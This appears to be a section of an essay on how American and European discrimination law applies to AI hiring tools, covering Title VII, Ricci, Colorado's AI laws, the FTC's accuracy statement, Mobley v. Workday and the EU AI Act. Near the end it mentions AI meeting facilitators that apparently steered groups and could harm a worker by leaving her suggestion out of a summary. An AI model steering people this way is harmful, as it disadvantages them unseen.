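Warning applicants that a hiring tool may be biased should make those it rejects more willing to question its decisions, but it could also discourage people from applying. Irlenbusch and colleagues cite evidence that workers choose algorithmic hiring more often when they know the algorithm ignores gender. An employer whose tool ignores gender could tell applicants so and explain how to appeal. But a tool that ignores stated gender can still respond to the way an applicant writes, so this statement may reassure applicants more than it should.

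## What discrimination law requires of such tools

An American employer can break discrimination law in two ways. It can treat someone worse because of their group, or it can use a rule that looks neutral but shuts out one group more than another without a good enough reason. The designer of a hiring tool may have to consider applicants' race or sex to avoid the second, which can lead to the first.

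Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers two kinds of discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Lawyers call them disparate treatment (different treatment) and disparate impact (unequal effect).

### Different treatment and unequal effect

A tool that mirrors recruiters can discriminate directly or through its unequal effect. If it rejects Ruth but would have accepted the same application under a man's name, her sex made the difference, though a court might still want proof that somebody at the company intended this. If the tool never sees a name but marks down people who hedge, and women hedge more than men, Ruth would probably have to base her claim on the tool's unequal effect on women.

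The Supreme Court recognized discrimination claims based on unequal effect in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with doing the jobs well, and both kept out more Black workers than white ones. Lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company.

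Congress wrote the disparate impact rule into Title VII in 1991. It applies, for example, when a hiring tool selects women at a much lower rate than men. A rejected woman must first show that the tool caused the gap. The employer must then show that the tool is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, she can still win by showing that it refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller gap. Software may make such alternatives easier to find, because a developer can train several models and compare their accuracy and gaps.

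### New Haven's promotion exam

*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) shows how an employer trying to avoid a lawsuit under one rule can be sued under the other. New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters exams for promotion. On the lieutenants' exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed, compared with 6 of 19 Black candidates and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates. The Black and Hispanic pass rates were 0.54 and 0.34 times the white rate, far below the four-fifths threshold. The city feared a lawsuit over unequal effect and threw out the results. A group of mostly white firefighters then sued over different treatment.

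The firefighters won five to four. The Court held that an employer may not discard results because of race unless it has a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping them would make it liable for unequal effect. The low ratios were not enough, because the city also needed strong evidence that the exam was not job-related or that the city had refused an equally good alternative.

But the Court said an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance. Choosing a better model before anyone applies looks like designing a fair test, while reordering applicants after seeing their scores looks more like what New Haven did. The distinction is harder to apply when the vendor retrains the tool every month.

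### Which corrections are at risk

Since 1991, Title VII has also banned employers from adjusting scores, setting different cutoffs or otherwise altering the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was reacting to public employment services that had ranked applicants' test scores only against those of people in the same racial group.

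The ban has no exception that would let an employer add 5 points to women's scores, even if it can prove that its test underrates them by that amount. The employer would have to fix or replace the test. It is less clear whether a language model's score for a CV counts as a "test", or whether the ban covers people who have not applied for anything, such as those in LinkedIn's search results.

| Method | Risk of different treatment | Risk of unequal effect |
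|---|---|---|
| Copying past choices | High if identity cues change the result | High if past choices favoured one group |
| Adding points, separate cutoffs or re-ranking by group | Highest, because of the ban on changing scores | Lower |
| Reweighting records or constraining the model in training | Disputed, because the finished tool can ignore group but its developer did not | Lower if the correction works on real applicants |
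| Hiding identity cues | Low | Remains if the wording still lowers one group's scores |
| Replacing biased ratings with a work sample | Low if the aim is a better measure | Lower if the ratings caused the gap |

The safest correction is therefore one that makes the tool better at identifying good workers. An employer that replaces managers' ratings because managers underrated qualified women can defend the change without mentioning a target share of women. But it needs evidence that the ratings were wrong, the same evidence it needs to choose between the two assumptions about what records show.

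### The federal case against unequal-effect liability

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate the use of unequal-effect liability "to the maximum degree possible". According to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, the EEOC stopped investigations based on such liability. Kalpana Kotagal, the commission's only Democratic appointee, objected that employers increasingly use AI tools that can contain inherent biases.

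The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) makes the fullest legal argument for the change. The office, the part of the Justice Department that advises the executive branch, argues that nearly every hiring requirement affects some group more than another, so an employer that fears lawsuits over its hiring numbers has a reason to hire by race. It concludes that the EEOC's reading of Title VII, including its 1978 guidelines, is unconstitutional.

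The lawyers would keep unequal-effect liability only to detect practices that probably conceal intentional discrimination. An employer would need to show only that a practice reasonably serves a valid purpose. A plaintiff would have to prove that an alternative works just as well, taking its cost into account. Under this reading, an employer could probably reject a model with a much smaller selection gap because that model disagreed with past recruiters slightly more often, even if the recruiters were wrong.

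The worry about incentives is reasonable, since New Haven did discard its results because of race. But a search for hidden motives works badly for software. An employer may not know that the tool it bought marks down words women use more often, and women still lose jobs because of it. *Griggs* also counts against this reading, because the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that this finding was controversial and that there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination.

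The opinion also puts some corrections for bias at legal risk, because it treats even race-neutral actions as intentional discrimination when they are "motivated by the purpose of altering racial balance". A plaintiff could use this argument against Pymetrics, which looked for a different model whenever one failed its four-fifths test. The company could answer that *Ricci* lets an employer consider fairness while designing a test, and that its models never used race to score applicants.

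Employers that openly favour a group have lost another protection. At the end of June 2026 the EEOC withdrew its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action. The law firm Venable's alert *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that employers can no longer defend themselves by saying they relied on those guidelines in good faith.

The opinion does not change the statute. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that it lacks the force of law and that employers can still be liable for unequal effects. Former EEOC officials have published a rebuttal calling the opinion legally flawed, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. A company that does not correct a biased tool may therefore face a lower risk of federal enforcement, but rejected applicants can still sue.

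### Colorado's first law and its replacement

In a 2024 law, SB 24-205, Colorado tried to make companies look for bias in AI systems before it harmed anyone. The law covered systems that played a substantial part in important decisions, including hiring. Developers and the companies using their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", which included unlawful unequal effects on different groups. An employer using such a system also had to write a risk policy and assess the system's impact.

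The law never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026 after industry complained. xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, challenged it on constitutional grounds, and the Justice Department joined the lawsuit on 24 April, as PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* reports. Three days later a federal court blocked enforcement. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains that the court did this because a replacement law was likely, and that it did not rule on xAI's arguments.

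Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News (2026) that the first had been "pretty aggressive". The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's challenge, which was still pending in May, could delay it.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, along with the risk policies and impact assessments, so it does not require anyone to test a tool for discrimination in advance. It confirms that developers and employers can be liable under the state's existing discrimination laws when a tool materially influences a decision. Courts will divide liability according to each company's fault, and neither company can use a contract to shift liability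 for its own discrimination to the other.

Most of the new duties concern information. An employer must tell applicants that it uses such a tool, and within 30 days of rejecting someone it must explain the part the tool played. The applicant can then ask the employer to correct wrong facts and, where commercially reasonable, ask for a review by a person. If the tool wrongly recorded that Ruth has no degree, she can ask for a correction. If it gave her a low score because she writes modestly, she can only ask for a review.

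The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, must look at the original evidence and must not simply accept the tool's output. The last condition matters because people in the CV-screening experiment followed biased advice very closely. By the day the law takes effect, the attorney general must write rules that fill in the details. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, usually after giving a company 60 days to fix the problem.

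### Whether a corrected score is false

Colorado's first law also drew the objection that correcting bias makes an AI system less truthful. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order claiming that the law could "force AI models to produce false results". He told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that polices deceptive business practices, to explain when such state laws conflict with the federal ban on deception.

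In its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (July 2026), the FTC argues that customers expect an AI system to pursue the goal they gave it. A company that secretly steers the system towards another goal may be deceiving them, even if it does so to comply with state law. The FTC thinks Colorado's replacement law still pressures developers to do this, because they can be liable for discrimination by their customers. Ordinary mistakes by a model don't count as deception, and a company may avoid the problem by telling customers clearly what the system is designed to do.

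The argument is strong in some cases. Suppose an employer asks for the ten applicants most likely to do a job well, and the vendor quietly reserves four places for women. The employer will think all ten were chosen for their predicted performance. If that isn't true, the vendor has misled its customer, even if it had good reasons.

But it doesn't follow from this argument that an uncorrected score is accurate. Suppose a man and a woman each have a 70 percent chance of doing a job well. Managers give a good rating to every man who does well but to only 80 percent of the women who do, and they never give one to a weak worker. A model trained on their ratings gives the man a score of 70 percent and the woman 56 percent (0.7 × 0.8).

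The 56 percent accurately predicts how the managers would rate her but underestimates how well she would work. If the vendor sells it as an estimate of her work, the uncorrected score is misleading, and dividing it by 0.8 restores the true 70 percent. But if the managers were right and her chance really was 56 percent, the same correction would make the score wrong. A developer needs evidence about how accurate the managers' ratings were before it can know which score is right.

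In comments to the FTC, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) argued that a language model's accuracy measures how well it matches its training text, not the facts. The National Consumer Law Center's comment, *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, disputes the claim that reducing bias makes systems less accurate. Whether it does depends on whether the original records were sound.

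Not all business comments supported the government. Beaudet, writing for the Digital Chamber, an industry group, argued that presenting an uncorrected system's output as an objective score carries the greater risk. One of his examples was a leading model's bias against women when it writes and rates résumés. Under its own theory of deception, the FTC could accuse a vendor of deceiving customers if it sold such a score as a measure of merit.

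It is also doubtful that the FTC can set aside Colorado's law this way. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, argued that the agency cannot override state law with a policy statement. A state law that bans discrimination does not obviously require vendors to deceive customers, since a vendor can correct its tool and disclose the correction. However, Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the agency could argue that state laws encourage changes too complicated to disclose fully.

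Disclosure can create a new problem. A vendor that tells employers "we move women up the list until they hold 40 percent of the places" avoids deceiving them, but it also gives every man who narrowly missed the list evidence of different treatment. A vendor that says "we replaced managers' ratings with a marked work sample" does not have this problem.

### Vendors and the other states

*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether Title VII covers companies that sell hiring software, which usually don't hire the applicants they screen. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says that employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In July 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let his unequal-effect claims proceed, on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent.

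In May 2025 the judge allowed the age claims to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join. Neither decision settled whether the software discriminates. But if vendors can be liable as agents, an applicant doesn't have to sue each employer separately over a tool the employers share. That matters because employers that share a vendor may reject the same people, as Bommasani and colleagues found.

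The states differ on whether an applicant has to prove intent. According to the National Law Review, the laws in California and Illinois cover unequal effects, while Texas requires intent. It also reports that vendors can be liable in California and that individuals can sue in Illinois. A tool that unintentionally lowers women's scores because of their wording could therefore create legal problems in California but not under the Texas AI law.

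California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, make anti-bias testing relevant to a company's defence. Connecticut's new law lets courts treat such testing as a mitigating factor. These rules give employers a reason to test for bias even when they don't have to. Without them, a cautious employer might avoid testing, since a result showing a gap between groups could help a plaintiff.

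### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI systems for recruiting, filtering applications and evaluating candidates as high-risk. Developers must examine their training data for biases likely to lead to discrimination and take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. They must also design the systems so that people can oversee them. These obligations were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027. Ordinary EU discrimination law, which also covers unequal effects, applies in the meantime.

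Developers need group labels to measure bias, but European privacy law restricts the use of especially sensitive data, including ethnicity, religion and health. The Act allows developers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic data, would not be adequate. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

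This removes a legal obstacle, but a company like LinkedIn, which doesn't know most of its members' race, would still have to ask them or guess. Sex is not on the list of especially sensitive data, so measuring a gap between men and women is legally easier.

Even where the law permits a tool to use the data, it limits the corrections the tool can make. In *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a German rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men where women were underrepresented. But in *Badeck* (2000) it accepted a rule guaranteeing interviews to qualified women in such cases. Re-ranking a shortlist is therefore probably easier to defend in Europe than automatically choosing a woman for the job, though neither case involved software. Re-ranking would be harder to defend if it moved a woman above a better-qualified man.

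### Meeting facilitators

Most rules written for AI cover tools that help decide who gets a job, a loan or something similar. An AI assistant that runs a meeting may fall outside them, even if it affects who becomes the team's leader.

Colorado's replacement law covers decisions about employment, but it excludes systems that only summarize or organize information for people to review, without producing a recommendation or ranking that influences the outcome. An assistant that recommended Martin would not fit this exclusion. But it is unclear whether the law covers choosing Ruth or Martin to lead a project, because they already work for the company and the law applies to opportunities that create or may create an employment relationship.

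Europe's rules cover more workplace uses. They apply to systems that help decide promotions, assign tasks according to people's behaviour or traits, or monitor performance. They could cover an assistant that scored each team member's leadership, but probably not one that only kept the discussion moving.

Summaries are excluded on the assumption that they leave the decision to people. But the facilitators in the charity experiment seem to have steered groups without recommending anything. An assistant could similarly hurt Ruth's chances by leaving her best suggestion out of a summary.

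Title VII still applies to an employer that uses such an assistant. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a worker challenging a transfer as discriminatory must show some harm to the terms of her job, but the harm need not be significant. If leading the project brought better pay or duties and Ruth lost it because of her sex, she might have a case. She would first have to find out what the assistant had left out. Colorado requires employers to keep records for the tools its law covers, so if the assistant was exempt, she might have no record to check.
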